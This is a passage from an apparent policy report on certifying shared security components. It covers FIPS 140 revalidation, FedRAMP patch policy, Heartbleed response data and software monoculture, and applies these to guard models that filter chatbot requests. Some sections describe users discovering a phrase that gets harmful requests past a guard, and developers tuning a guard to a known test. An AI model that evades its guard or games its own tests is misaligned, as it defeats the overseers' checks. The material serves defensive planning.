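The count is too weak to support that conclusion. A module may have no recorded update because its certificate is only a few months old, or because nobody has found a flaw in it. The vendor may have sent its customers a patch without asking the CMVP to validate it. A fixed module can also get a new certificate, as OpenSSL's did in 2008, which leaves the old record unchanged. A recorded update may only add an operating system, so we can't assume that vendors fixed flaws in the other 22%.

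Peter Hesse, commenting on Hurst's post, thought the figure reflected vendors' incentive to leave bugs alone, since a fix means paying for a new validation and waiting a year. He also noted that a module untouched since 2019 looks the same on NIST's list as one its vendor has patched 11 times. A new scheme could easily avoid this by publishing the date and reason for every change. Buyers would then have information that a certificate lacks. According to Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, a certificate shows only which version passed.

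### The 96-hour conflict

Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. Anyone who stole an authority's private key could impersonate websites, so industry rules require authorities to keep their keys in a device validated under FIPS 140 at level 3 or higher, or under a suitable Common Criteria standard. Another rule requires them to act on a critical vulnerability within 96 hours.

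Josh Aas, who runs the organisation behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, saw that these rules could conflict. In *HSM FIPS validation and critical vulnerabilities* (2016), he asked what an authority should do if the only fix for a critical flaw was new firmware that the CMVP had not validated. The authority would break the first rule by installing the firmware and could break the second by not installing it.

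The 96-hour rule gave an authority two alternatives if it could not fix the flaw in time. It could make and carry out a plan to reduce the danger, or document why the flaw needed no fix, for example because other controls would stop an attack. Aas thought the second alternative was the only one available, and he disliked it because every authority would say that its devices were well protected. The same excuse would justify leaving any machine not directly exposed to the internet unpatched.

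He did not discuss making a plan, which would have let an authority restrict access to the device while waiting for validated firmware. That is reasonable for a week or two but much less so for a year. The two rules should have included an order of priority.

### The CMVP's routes for changed modules

Vendors asked for a better way to handle security fixes. *Revalidation in response to CVE* (Deboyser, 2017) described a working group that had been meeting monthly because FIPS 140 needed a dedicated framework for these fixes.

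By 2020 the CMVP had a special process for recertifying modules changed to fix flaws in the public CVE list. According to *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), an article by the testing laboratory atsec, NIST charged no fee for this process. A laboratory repeated only the relevant tests, and the CMVP reviewed the result as quickly as it would a minor update. The certificate kept its original expiry date. If a vendor changed more than 30% of the security-relevant parts of a module, the module needed a new validation.

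Those rules applied to FIPS 140-2, and FIPS 140-3 has a similar system. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) lists 11 routes besides a full validation, including separate ones for CVE fixes, rebranding, new operating systems and changes that do not affect security. A later edition, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), lets vendors combine some of these routes in one submission.

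These routes help only while the CMVP accepts changes to the certificate. In *End of the line for the OpenSSL FIPS Object Module?*, Marquess (2015) warned users that OpenSSL could no longer add platforms to certificate #1747, at least temporarily, because of a problem that looked trivial. He said the restriction also ruined the economics of a planned successor.

While a fix is waiting for approval, agencies have to decide which version to run. In NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated December 2026), the CMVP confirms that only the old version remains validated, but strongly recommends installing the patch and then submitting the new version through the expedited route. The CMVP leaves the decision to each agency because it has neither the information nor the authority to decide for them.

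This advice is sensible but doesn't fit well with NIST's statement that unvalidated cryptography counts as no protection. An agency that installs a patch immediately, as the CMVP recommends, is by that definition sending its data unencrypted until the new certificate arrives. NIST's page gives no deadline for the expedited review, so the agency can't tell how long the wait will be.

### FedRAMP's answer

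FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, went further and said which requirement it would usually put first. Cloud providers had complained for years that they often needed to patch software faster than anyone could test and revalidate it, according to FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024).

The FedRAMP policy approved in January 2025 gives providers two options. A provider on the "update stream" installs the latest fixes whether or not the CMVP has validated them. A provider on the "validated module stream" installs only validated versions. FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers the update stream, because using a module with a known flaw can be riskier than using an unvalidated one. It adds that staying on an old module can force a provider to keep old versions of other software too.

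Providers must state which stream they use by default and tell agencies which module versions they are running. If an update would remove a known flaw, they must install it promptly where feasible, even if the update has not been validated. They must keep evidence that each new major version of an update-stream module was submitted to the CMVP within six months of release. The policy allows for cases where an old validated module is safer, such as when other protections already block the attack.

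Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes cryptographic libraries for Java and C#, responded in August 2025 by announcing an update stream for its validated modules. It told customers that they could install patches without breaking compliance as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. FedRAMP is slightly more lenient, since it generally prefers the update even when those functions have changed.

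An update can also introduce a new flaw. OpenSSL's table lists one that appeared in version 3.0.4, which the CMVP never validated, and another that affects only the unvalidated 3.6 module. Users who stayed on a validated version avoided both, but those on 3.1.2 had five known flaws to work around. This small sample therefore supports FedRAMP's priorities.

The policy weakens the certificate, because a provider can spend years running code that has been submitted but not yet approved, and that no laboratory has tested in that exact form. This matters little for a small fix, which leaves most of the validated code unchanged.

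### New algorithms for the quantum threat

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments want their suppliers to move to new algorithms. The two main ones are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. OpenSSL's users waited 19 months for a certificate that covered these algorithms, and the module was with the CMVP for most of that time.

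The update stream did not help buyers during this wait. On 5 October 2026, FedRAMP added a note to its current rules, *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), to say that new algorithms do not count as an update to a validated module. A provider could install OpenSSL 3.5 to get a bug fix, but could not use its ML-KEM implementation as validated cryptography. The distinction is reasonable because no laboratory had tested any earlier version of the new code as part of a validated module.

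Chidambaram (2026), in *OpenSSL and PQC/FIPS support*, described an organisation that had to move from FIPS 140-2 to 140-3 by September 2026 and also wanted post-quantum algorithms. It could combine the OpenSSL 3.5 library with the validated 3.1.2 module, but that module lacked those algorithms. Neil Horman of OpenSSL replied that the organisation would need the newer module, which was still under review.

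OpenSSL fixed its module during the review. It had submitted version 3.5.4, but the certificate covers 3.5.9, which Mado no Mori (2026), a Japanese software site, reported as a new release on 30 September 2026. By then the developers had fixed two more flaws inside the boundary. If the CMVP had insisted on the original version, the new certificate would have covered a module with two known flaws, much like the 2025 certificate.

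Even so, the release was soon out of date. On 17 November, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), a French government notice, told users of the 3.5 series to upgrade to 3.5.10 because attackers could remotely disrupt earlier versions. When a flaw like this is outside the module boundary, a vendor can update the rest of the library and keep the validated module.

By December 2026, Hurst had found 23 certificate records, out of 854, for the new algorithms. Only 14 of the 23 covered ML-DSA. Eight of those 14 were for software, and the CMVP had issued six of the eight in November. Browsers and the ordinary version of OpenSSL already used post-quantum key agreement by default. The National Security Agency was urging a faster move, but Hurst warned that regulated buyers could be "stuck with a deadline and no way to meet it".

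Some manufacturers build OpenSSL directly into their programs. Updating the server's copy does not update the one inside the program, so even after a fix is certified, customers have to wait for a new version of the program.

The CMVP appears to be getting faster. In February 2026, CIQ, which supports Rocky Linux, expected its post-quantum module to be validated in the second quarter of 2027, according to insideHPC's *CIQ's NSS Module Achieves CAVP Certification for Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms* (2026). Hurst's December list already includes a certificate for the module.

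FedRAMP's 2025 policy may also allow a provider that encrypts data twice to use a validated module for only one of the layers. The provider could therefore add a post-quantum layer around its existing validated encryption before the new layer's module has its certificate. The extra layer makes encryption somewhat slower and doesn't protect signatures, but it protects data that an attacker might record now and decrypt years later.

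### Approving changes in advance

All the CMVP's routes begin after the vendor has changed the module. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes along with the device, under a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits with its original application. Congress explicitly authorized this in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

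In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change is in the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Otherwise it generally has to apply again.

The maker of a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans might plan to retrain it every three months with scans from more hospitals, and promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of the confirmed tumours in a test set. The maker can immediately release any version that meets this threshold. Recommending treatment is a different use, so adding it would require a new approval however well the program scores.

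The EU's AI Act has a related rule for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The developer must have the system assessed before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance with the Act and the developer did not plan for it in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the developer defined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count.

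Most guard models for ordinary chatbots would not be high-risk under the Act, but a certification scheme could borrow the rule. The rule's weakness is that developers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, so they would decide both whether they had planned for a change and whether it mattered. Under the FDA's method, an outside body approves the list of changes and the tests before the developer has a new version it wants to sell.

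### A guard model retrained every three weeks

A developer that retrains its guard every three weeks releases about 17 versions a year. The table shows how far the certified version would lag behind the latest release under different approval times.

| How the scheme approves each version | Time | Newer versions released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation | 12 months | 17 |
| As fast as the 2007 OpenSSL fix | 114 days | 5 |
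| Automatic tests under an approved plan | 1 day | 0 |

Only the last option works at this pace. FedRAMP's update stream would be fast enough, but its logic does not apply to retraining. When a programmer corrects one line of a cryptographic module, a reviewer can see that the rest of the code is the same. Retraining can alter any of the model's weights, so a guard retrained on new slang may start to miss requests it used to catch. The laboratory should therefore repeat the whole test for every version. Once people have labelled a few thousand requests, running a guard on them takes little human work.

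An FDA-style plan would suit routine retraining best, with different treatment for larger changes:

| Change to the guard | What the scheme should require |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new examples, with the same policy and languages | The automatic tests in the plan |
| A new threshold within a range that the laboratory has tested | The automatic tests in the plan |
| A new language | New test requests, then an addition to the certificate |
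| A new category of harm | New labels and tests, then an addition to the certificate |
| A different underlying model | A new certificate |

The plan should compare every version with a fixed standard, rather than with the version before it. If each version could be up to half a percentage point worse than the last, a guard that caught 95% of harmful requests could be down to 86.5% after 17 versions, even though every version passed.

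A laboratory that often uses small test sets will also pass or fail some versions wrongly by chance. Suppose the pass mark is 94% and every version really catches 95% of harmful requests. With a test of 1,000 requests, a version would fail by chance about 7% of the time, so the developer would have roughly a 70% chance of at least one false failure in a year. A guard that catches only 93% would pass the same test about one time in eight. With 10,000 requests, both kinds of mistake become very rare.

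The developer should not run these tests itself, although manufacturers normally run their own under an FDA plan. People who want to misuse a chatbot look for wording that the guard will miss, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance to avoid detection. Testing every three weeks also makes it more important to keep the test requests secret, because the developer gets more chances to train its guard towards the test. When the laboratory replaces some of the requests, it should also run the old version of the guard on the new requests, so that a harder test is not mistaken for a worse guard.

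A plan also has to allow for emergencies. If users discover a phrase that gets any request past the guard, the developer may need to release a fix within hours, before the laboratory can finish testing it. The scheme could let the developer keep the certificate for a few days after the release while the laboratory completes its tests. Vendors had no such grace period in 2007, so those that installed OpenSSL's patch lost their validated status for three months.

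## Responding when a shared component fails

A fix protects a product only after the product's owner installs it, and the products that use a popular component may have hundreds of thousands of owners. Heartbleed is the best-measured case of how so many owners respond. The fix needed no revalidation, so owners could install it as soon as they had it.

### How many sites were exposed

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the internet for Heartbleed two days after the disclosure. They sent each server an empty heartbeat request with no padding and a stated length of zero. Correct servers ignored the request, but servers with the bug replied with padding of their own. This let the researchers identify faulty servers without reading their memory. They tested the million most popular websites repeatedly, and every eight hours they tested a new random sample of 1% of public internet addresses.

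Many sites had already installed the fix by the first scan, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been exposed at the start. They found that 60% of popular secure sites had the heartbeat feature, and that 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected. The upper limit, which assumes that all of those had the bug, was 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55% of popular secure sites.

The lower limit comes from a survey done before the disclosure. In that survey, 32.6% of secure sites supported newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat. Of those sites, 72.7% ran affected server software, which gives 0.326 × 0.727, or about 24% of secure sites.

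Netcraft's figure of 17.5% is lower than the 24 to 55% estimate mainly because it covers all secure sites with a certificate from a recognised authority. The higher estimate covers only popular sites, which were more likely to run a recent version of OpenSSL. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* gives the same explanation for why its estimate is higher than Netcraft's.

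| Source | What it counted | Had the heartbeat feature | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | Secure sites among the million most popular | 60% | 24–55% at disclosure, 11% two days later |
| Zhang and colleagues | Certificates of the million most popular sites | Not given | About 29% at some point |
| Netcraft | All secure sites with a recognised certificate | 17.5% | Up to 17.5% |
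| Durumeric and colleagues | All secure web servers, including office devices | 11.4% | 5.9% two days later |

The last row represents about 2 million servers. The true number was probably a little higher, because a bug made the scanner record a server as safe if the test timed out.

### Who heard first

Google patched its servers on 21 March 2014, the day it found Heartbleed. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many companies, learned of the bug privately and patched on 31 March. Google did not tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April.

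Most websites get OpenSSL as part of an operating system, so the companies and projects that package those systems most needed early warning of Heartbleed. Red Hat, Debian and a few others had less than a day's notice. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none, so their customers had to wait for a fix after the bug was public.

The short notice was partly bad luck, because OpenSSL decided to release the fix quickly when it learned that a second group had found the bug. Each extra organisation told about the bug also made a leak more likely. But Google had known about the bug for 11 days before it told OpenSSL, the only group that could fix it for everyone.

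Durumeric and colleagues saw the first attack 21 hours and 29 minutes after Heartbleed was disclosed, aimed at 13 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They found no earlier attempts in the traffic they had recorded from four networks. This is good evidence that nobody was scanning widely for the bug in the months before the disclosure, but the records had long gaps, and a careful attacker with a few chosen targets would not have appeared in them.

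By the end of April the researchers had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. About two-thirds came from two public services that let anyone check a site for Heartbleed, so the total greatly overstates the number of real attackers.

OpenSSL's *Security Policy* now sets out who gets advance warning of a security fix. Two weeks before releasing a fix for anything but a minor flaw, the project usually sends details and patches to selected organisations, including makers of operating systems, projects derived from OpenSSL and some paying customers. Everyone else usually gets a week's notice of the release date and the severity, with no details. OpenSSL may stop warning an organisation that leaks the details.

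### Installing the fix

The biggest sites patched quickly. About 22 hours after the disclosure, only five of the 100 most popular sites were still vulnerable, and within 48 hours all of the top 500 were safe. Smaller sites were slower. Between 9 April and 4 June, the vulnerable share of secure sites in the top million fell from 11.5% to 3.1%, but nearly all of the drop came in the first two weeks or so, and most sites still vulnerable after that stayed unpatched.

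Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of the vulnerable servers but only 9% of all secure servers. Between 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all secure servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few of these companies patched their machines. Telephoning the operators of all ten networks might have done more good than another week of news coverage.

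Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether telling owners directly helps. They looked up the email address for reporting abuse on each network with vulnerable servers, which gave them 4,648 contacts responsible for about 150,000 machines. They left out devices such as printers, because the owners often had no fix to install. They randomly divided the contacts into two groups and emailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May. Each email listed the vulnerable machines and linked to instructions.

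| Time after the first emails | Contacted group that had begun patching | Group not yet contacted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the contacted group was 47% more likely to have started patching, a difference of 12.7 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, we can be confident that the emails caused the difference, prompting roughly 290 of the 2,308 contacts in that group to act. The emails had this effect even though Heartbleed had already been in the news for three weeks.

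The researchers counted a contact as patching if it fixed even one machine on its list, so the share of machines fixed may have been lower than the share of contacts that patched. Both groups later levelled off at about 57%, so more than 40% of contacts had apparently done nothing.

All 17 network operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had acted on it, so ignorance of the bug doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. They most often said that they did not control the machines that were still vulnerable, or that they had missed them in their own checks. Seventeen volunteers are too few to represent all operators, but their answers suggest that a list of specific machines is more useful than a general warning.

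### Replacing exposed keys

Installing the fix stopped new leaks but did nothing about keys that an attacker had already copied. A website's private key has a matching certificate, a public document (unrelated to FIPS certificates) that links the site's name to the key. After Heartbleed, a careful owner had to:

1. install the fixed version of OpenSSL;
2. create a new private key;
3. get a new certificate for that key;
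4. revoke the old certificate, so that browsers could learn to reject it.

Zhang and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet to identify 107,712 certificates on popular sites whose keys could have leaked through Heartbleed. By 30 April, more than three weeks after the bug's disclosure, owners had not replaced 73% of these certificates and had not revoked 87%.

To find sites that had already patched, the researchers looked for servers that supported heartbeats but lacked a feature that OpenSSL has never had. They tested this method on servers that the Michigan team had earlier found to be vulnerable, and it correctly identified 98% of them.

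Durumeric and colleagues report an even worse figure. Among sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, 73% of servers had the fix within a month, but only 10% of the sites had a new certificate. The two studies do not conflict, since the 10% figure leaves out owners who patched and replaced everything in the first two days.

Some owners replaced the certificate but kept the same private key, which gave them no protection. In the Michigan study, 14% of the slow sites that got a new certificate made this mistake. Zhang and colleagues found it in 4% of the replacements they attributed to Heartbleed. In the same group, 60% of the old certificates had not been revoked. About a fifth of those would stay valid for at least two more years, and a thief could keep impersonating the site during that time.

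Revocation worked poorly. Many browsers did not check whether an ordinary certificate had been revoked. Cloudflare revoked its customers' certificates in bulk and estimated that distributing the longer revocation list would cost about $400,000 a month. Revocations also fell every weekend, when the people who handled them were off work.

Most sites probably did not have their keys stolen through Heartbleed, but an ordinary site had no way to check because OpenSSL kept no record of heartbeat messages. More site owners should have replaced their keys, since doing so is a small burden compared with the harm from a stolen key.

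### The money that followed

In April 2014, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for neglected projects. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative gave OpenSSL, one of its first projects, enough money for two full-time developers and agreed to support an audit of its code.

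Funding for two developers was far more than the $2,000 a year OpenSSL had received in donations, but Marquess had asked for six. The initiative had pledges of more than $1 million a year, but OpenSSL had to share the money with other projects. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the initiative with a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation.

The funding's effect on security is hard to measure, because better-funded reviewers also find more flaws, so a count of flaws doesn't show whether the money helped. Two paid developers did work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but serious flaws remained. The DTLS flaw of September 2026, which could leak memory much as Heartbleed did, affected versions back to 1.0.2, according to The Hacker News. OpenSSL first released that version in January 2015, after the new money had arrived.

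Matt Caswell, OpenSSL's executive director, thinks companies are starting to forget what they learned from Heartbleed about funding. Caswell (2026), in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, praises Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that has supported the OpenSSL Foundation, and would like Britain to consider something similar. He has an interest in more funding, but he also has figures on how quickly the work is growing.

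OpenSSL's support contracts also affect who gets fixes. The project stopped releasing free security fixes for version 3.0 on 7 September 2026. Three weeks later it announced the DTLS flaw, and only customers with premium support could get a fixed 3.0 version from the project. Anyone else on 3.0 had to move to a newer version or rely on their operating system's maker for a fix. The contracts pay for developers, but they also leave some users with a known flaw that takes more work to remove.

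### When AI finds the flaws

In 2025, OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By October 2026 it was receiving as many as 70, an increase Caswell attributes to AI tools. Over 12 months the project received just over 400 vulnerability reports, and 43 of them led to a published CVE. An engineer still had to read and answer the rest, and proving that a flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming a dangerous one.

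Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, describes the same burden in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He writes that assessing each report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick. At half a day each, assessing 70 reports a month would alone take 35 working days, the work of more than one and a half full-time people.

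Most AI-written reports are no longer nonsense, so maintainers can't solve the problem by ignoring them. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) calls them "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. Many describe a real bug that an attacker could not exploit, so somebody who understands the program still has to decide whether each bug is a security risk.

AI systems, or people using them, found many of the flaws recently fixed in OpenSSL. The security company AISLE reported all 12 that the project fixed in January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* credits the company with five of the seven fixed in April. In June, OpenSSL credited a researcher working with Anthropic and its Claude model with reporting a serious flaw that might let attackers run their own code.

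The largest search is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and uses the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that only 217 of the flaws had been fixed after seven months. The count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares it with 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

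The fix rate of 0.6% (217 of 37,966 findings) is misleading because most of the findings are unchecked candidates. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Against those 6,000, the fix rate is closer to 4%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

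Even the fairer figure is low, and it supports Caswell's point that skilled people are the scarce resource. Anthropic also says human checking is the bottleneck. Companies that search other people's code should therefore send a tested fix with each report whenever they can. AISLE did this for some of its January findings, and OpenSSL adopted five of its fixes.

AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret for long. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues that secrecy protects users much less than it did, because attackers can ask a similar model to find the flaw. Valsorda used to lead security for the Go programming language and built one of the public Heartbleed checkers in 2014.

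OpenSSL's June announcement supports him. At least four of the flaws had more than one finder. Four parties separately reported one of them between 12 March and 28 May, and the project published it on 9 June, 89 days after the first report. Its policy allows this delay for flaws of moderate severity, which normally wait for the next scheduled release. It aims to publish serious flaws within a month, but the serious flaw in June and the DTLS flaw in September each took 43 days.

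Private warnings are still worth sending, because an operating system's maker needs time to prepare an update whether or not attackers know about the flaw. But if four honest parties can find the same flaw within three months, an attacker may find it too. The maker of a shared component should therefore plan for days of secrecy rather than months.

### An incident plan for a shared guard model

Suppose users discover a phrase that gets any harmful request past a guard model used in 100 products. This flaw would be easier to exploit than Heartbleed, because an attacker only has to paste the phrase into a chat window. The model's maker and the product owners need four things ready before this happens.

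The maker of a free guard model may not know who has downloaded it. A certification scheme could keep a register and require every product that advertises the certified guard to list its name, the guard's version and an emergency contact. Hosting companies that run the guard for many customers should register too, since one of them may be able to fix dozens of products at once. The scheme should send a test message every few months to check that the contacts work. In the Heartbleed experiment, 258 of the first 2,308 emails, about one in nine, came back as delivery failures. The register must be private, because an attacker could use it as a list of targets.

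Waiting two weeks, as in the OpenSSL case, would be too long when anyone can copy the phrase to get past the guard. The maker should first send owners a private warning that names the affected versions and tells them to switch to their fallback, but doesn't reveal the phrase. The fix can follow as soon as it is ready. If the phrase is already public, the maker should warn everyone immediately, since secrecy would only keep owners uninformed. Makers that run the guard on their own servers can install the fix for every customer themselves, which OpenSSL could not do. They should still try it on a small share of traffic first, because a bad fix would also reach everyone at once.

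**A fallback.** During Heartbleed, owners could not turn off the heartbeat with a simple setting. They had to rebuild OpenSSL without it, which was probably more work than installing the fix. A product that uses a guard should have a switch that its staff have already tested, and the right setting depends on what the product does:

| Product | What it could do until the fix arrives |
|---|---|
| General chatbot | Use a simpler backup guard and accept more false alarms |
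| Homework helper for children | Answer only questions on a list of school subjects |
| Assistant for chemists | Turn off answers about making hazardous substances |
| Forum that screens posts | Hold suspicious posts for a person to read |

Blocking everything is the safest fallback for most products, but owners will hesitate to use it if it shuts down their business, so a limited service they will use is better.

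Fixing the guard doesn't undo the harmful answers it has already let through, just as patching OpenSSL didn't recover stolen keys. An owner who has kept the old requests can run them through the fixed guard to find any that the old version allowed but the new one flags. The owner may then be able to close an attacker's account, remove a harmful post or warn someone in danger.

There can be many requests to check. A product with a million requests a day would have 30 million from the past month. If the two versions give different results for only 0.1% of them, people would have to read 30,000 requests, which would take 500 hours at one minute each. The owner should start with requests that contain the phrase or something close to it, then check other requests from the same accounts.

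To make this possible, the product has to record each request along with the guard's version, score and threshold. These records would contain private conversations, and their theft could do more harm than the original flaw. For an ordinary chatbot, keeping them for 30 days under strict access rules might be a reasonable compromise. A medical or legal service might keep only the scores and account numbers, but then it could not recheck what people had asked.

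This work requires people who are available when the flaw appears. If two full-time staff cost $200,000 a year each, 100 products could share them for $4,000 a year per product. The scheme should collect that money with the certification fee, since OpenSSL's experience in 2010 suggests that each owner will otherwise wait for somebody else to pay.

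## Deciding how many independent alternatives to keep

A good incident plan reduces the harm when a shared component fails. A certification scheme can also limit how many products fail together by certifying several components for the same job and encouraging developers to use different ones.

When products share a single component, experts have only one program to inspect, and its maker can fix a flaw for everyone with one release. Buyers can also compare products more easily, because any difference in results must come from something other than the shared component. With several components, a flaw in one affects fewer products, but each component needs its own developers, reviewers and certificate.

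### One library, two or four

Suppose two cryptographic libraries each have a 1% chance of a severe flaw in any year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both libraries have one in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

Real libraries are unlikely to be fully independent, since two teams may copy the same code or misread the same standard. Suppose a tenth of each library's failures come from a cause that affects every library at once. That common cause then has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and each library has a 0.9% chance of failing from a separate cause. The chance that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or 0.11%. Even this small overlap makes a joint failure roughly eleven times as likely as it would be if the libraries were independent.

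The table divides 100 products equally among the libraries.

| Libraries | At least one fails (independent) | All fail (independent) | All fail (a tenth of failures shared) | Average number of products affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 1 |

Adding libraries does not change how many products are affected in an average year, because four libraries fail four times as often as one but each failure affects a quarter as many products. Variety replaces a rare failure of everything with more frequent, smaller failures. This is better if harm grows faster than the number of products affected. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients elsewhere, for example, but not if every hospital's computers fail on the same day.

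The second library provides most of the protection against total failure. The third and fourth make each partial failure smaller but don't protect against causes that make all the libraries fail together.

The table also assumes that each of the four libraries would be as good as a single shared one. If four teams had to divide the same money and reviewers, each library might have a 1.5% chance of a severe flaw, and the average number of products affected would rise from 1 to 1.5.

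### Variety across products and redundancy within one

In the table, each product uses one library. A product could instead run two components and fail only if both failed. If all 100 products did this, the average number affected per year would fall from 1 to 0.01, or to 0.11 if a tenth of failures were shared.

This kind of redundancy does not work for every component. A web server that ran two TLS libraries could leak its memory through either of them, so the second would add risk. Redundancy does work for two layers of encryption, because an attacker has to break both. It also works for guard models, because a product can block a request if either guard flags it. The drawback is more false alarms. If each guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, the pair will wrongly flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

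Whether to use variety or redundancy depends on the threat. Someone who wants help with a serious crime can try every chatbot and needs only one whose guard fails. Variety across products helps that person, since the chance that at least one of four guards has a severe flaw is 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single shared guard. Redundancy inside each product is the better defence against this threat. Variety is more useful against harm to a product's own users. If a flaw makes homework helpers give children dangerous advice, fewer children are at risk when fewer of those products share the guard.

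### The monoculture debate of 2003

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security experts, blamed Microsoft's dominance for much of the danger on the internet. It cited an estimate that Windows had 94% of the American consumer market. A worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, could therefore exploit the same flaws in almost any machine it reached.

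The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" distinguished between having spare machines and having different ones. A spare protects against random faults, as a backup generator does, but if it has the same flaw as the original, the same attack disables both. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. It also called for Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that customers could switch more easily.

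The trade group that published the report had already argued against Microsoft's monopoly during the government's antitrust case, although it said the authors reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003) that diversity has a cost, since a company with two operating systems must write its own applications for both. He added that airlines buy few types of aircraft to save on maintenance, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. But an airline bears the cost of its own grounded fleet, whereas a vendor that chooses the same library as everyone else does not pay for the other vendors' failures.

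Customers might create some variety themselves. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of using popular software a "monoculture penalty" that makes rarer products more attractive. It predicted that customers' desire for compatibility would often outweigh this penalty.

Bruce Schneier was one of the seven authors but later had doubts. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, made three objections to the argument:

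- Computers with the same software have different firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- One system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less expert staff maintain.
- Two or three alternatives provide little diversity, so "two is little better than one".

The third objection is too strong if the main worry is that everything fails at once. In the example above, a second library cuts that risk from 1% to about 0.1%, even though the libraries share some causes of failure. The first objection is weaker for guard models than for operating systems, because a request that gets past a guard in one product will probably get past it in any other product with the same settings. The point about expertise applies to both guard models and operating systems. Geer himself later wrote in ACM Queue that having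 all computers alike and having them all different each have advantages.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but each copy is varied automatically. Microsoft had announced something like this for Windows Vista in 2006. The code is in a different place in memory on each machine, so an attack that depends on a fixed location usually fails. This takes little effort and leaves only one program to maintain. It would not have stopped Heartbleed, though, because the faulty server returned whatever was next to the request in memory, wherever the request was stored.

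### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. By the 1980s the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its wing flaps, and Swedish railways used pairs of programs for signals. If the two programs disagreed, the system could switch to a safe state, but it had no way to detect an error when both gave the same wrong output.

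Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

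The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. They did so 1,255 times, nearly ten times as often. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults were in more than one program. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side and 180 degrees if on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear, but the students found the same parts of the problem difficult.

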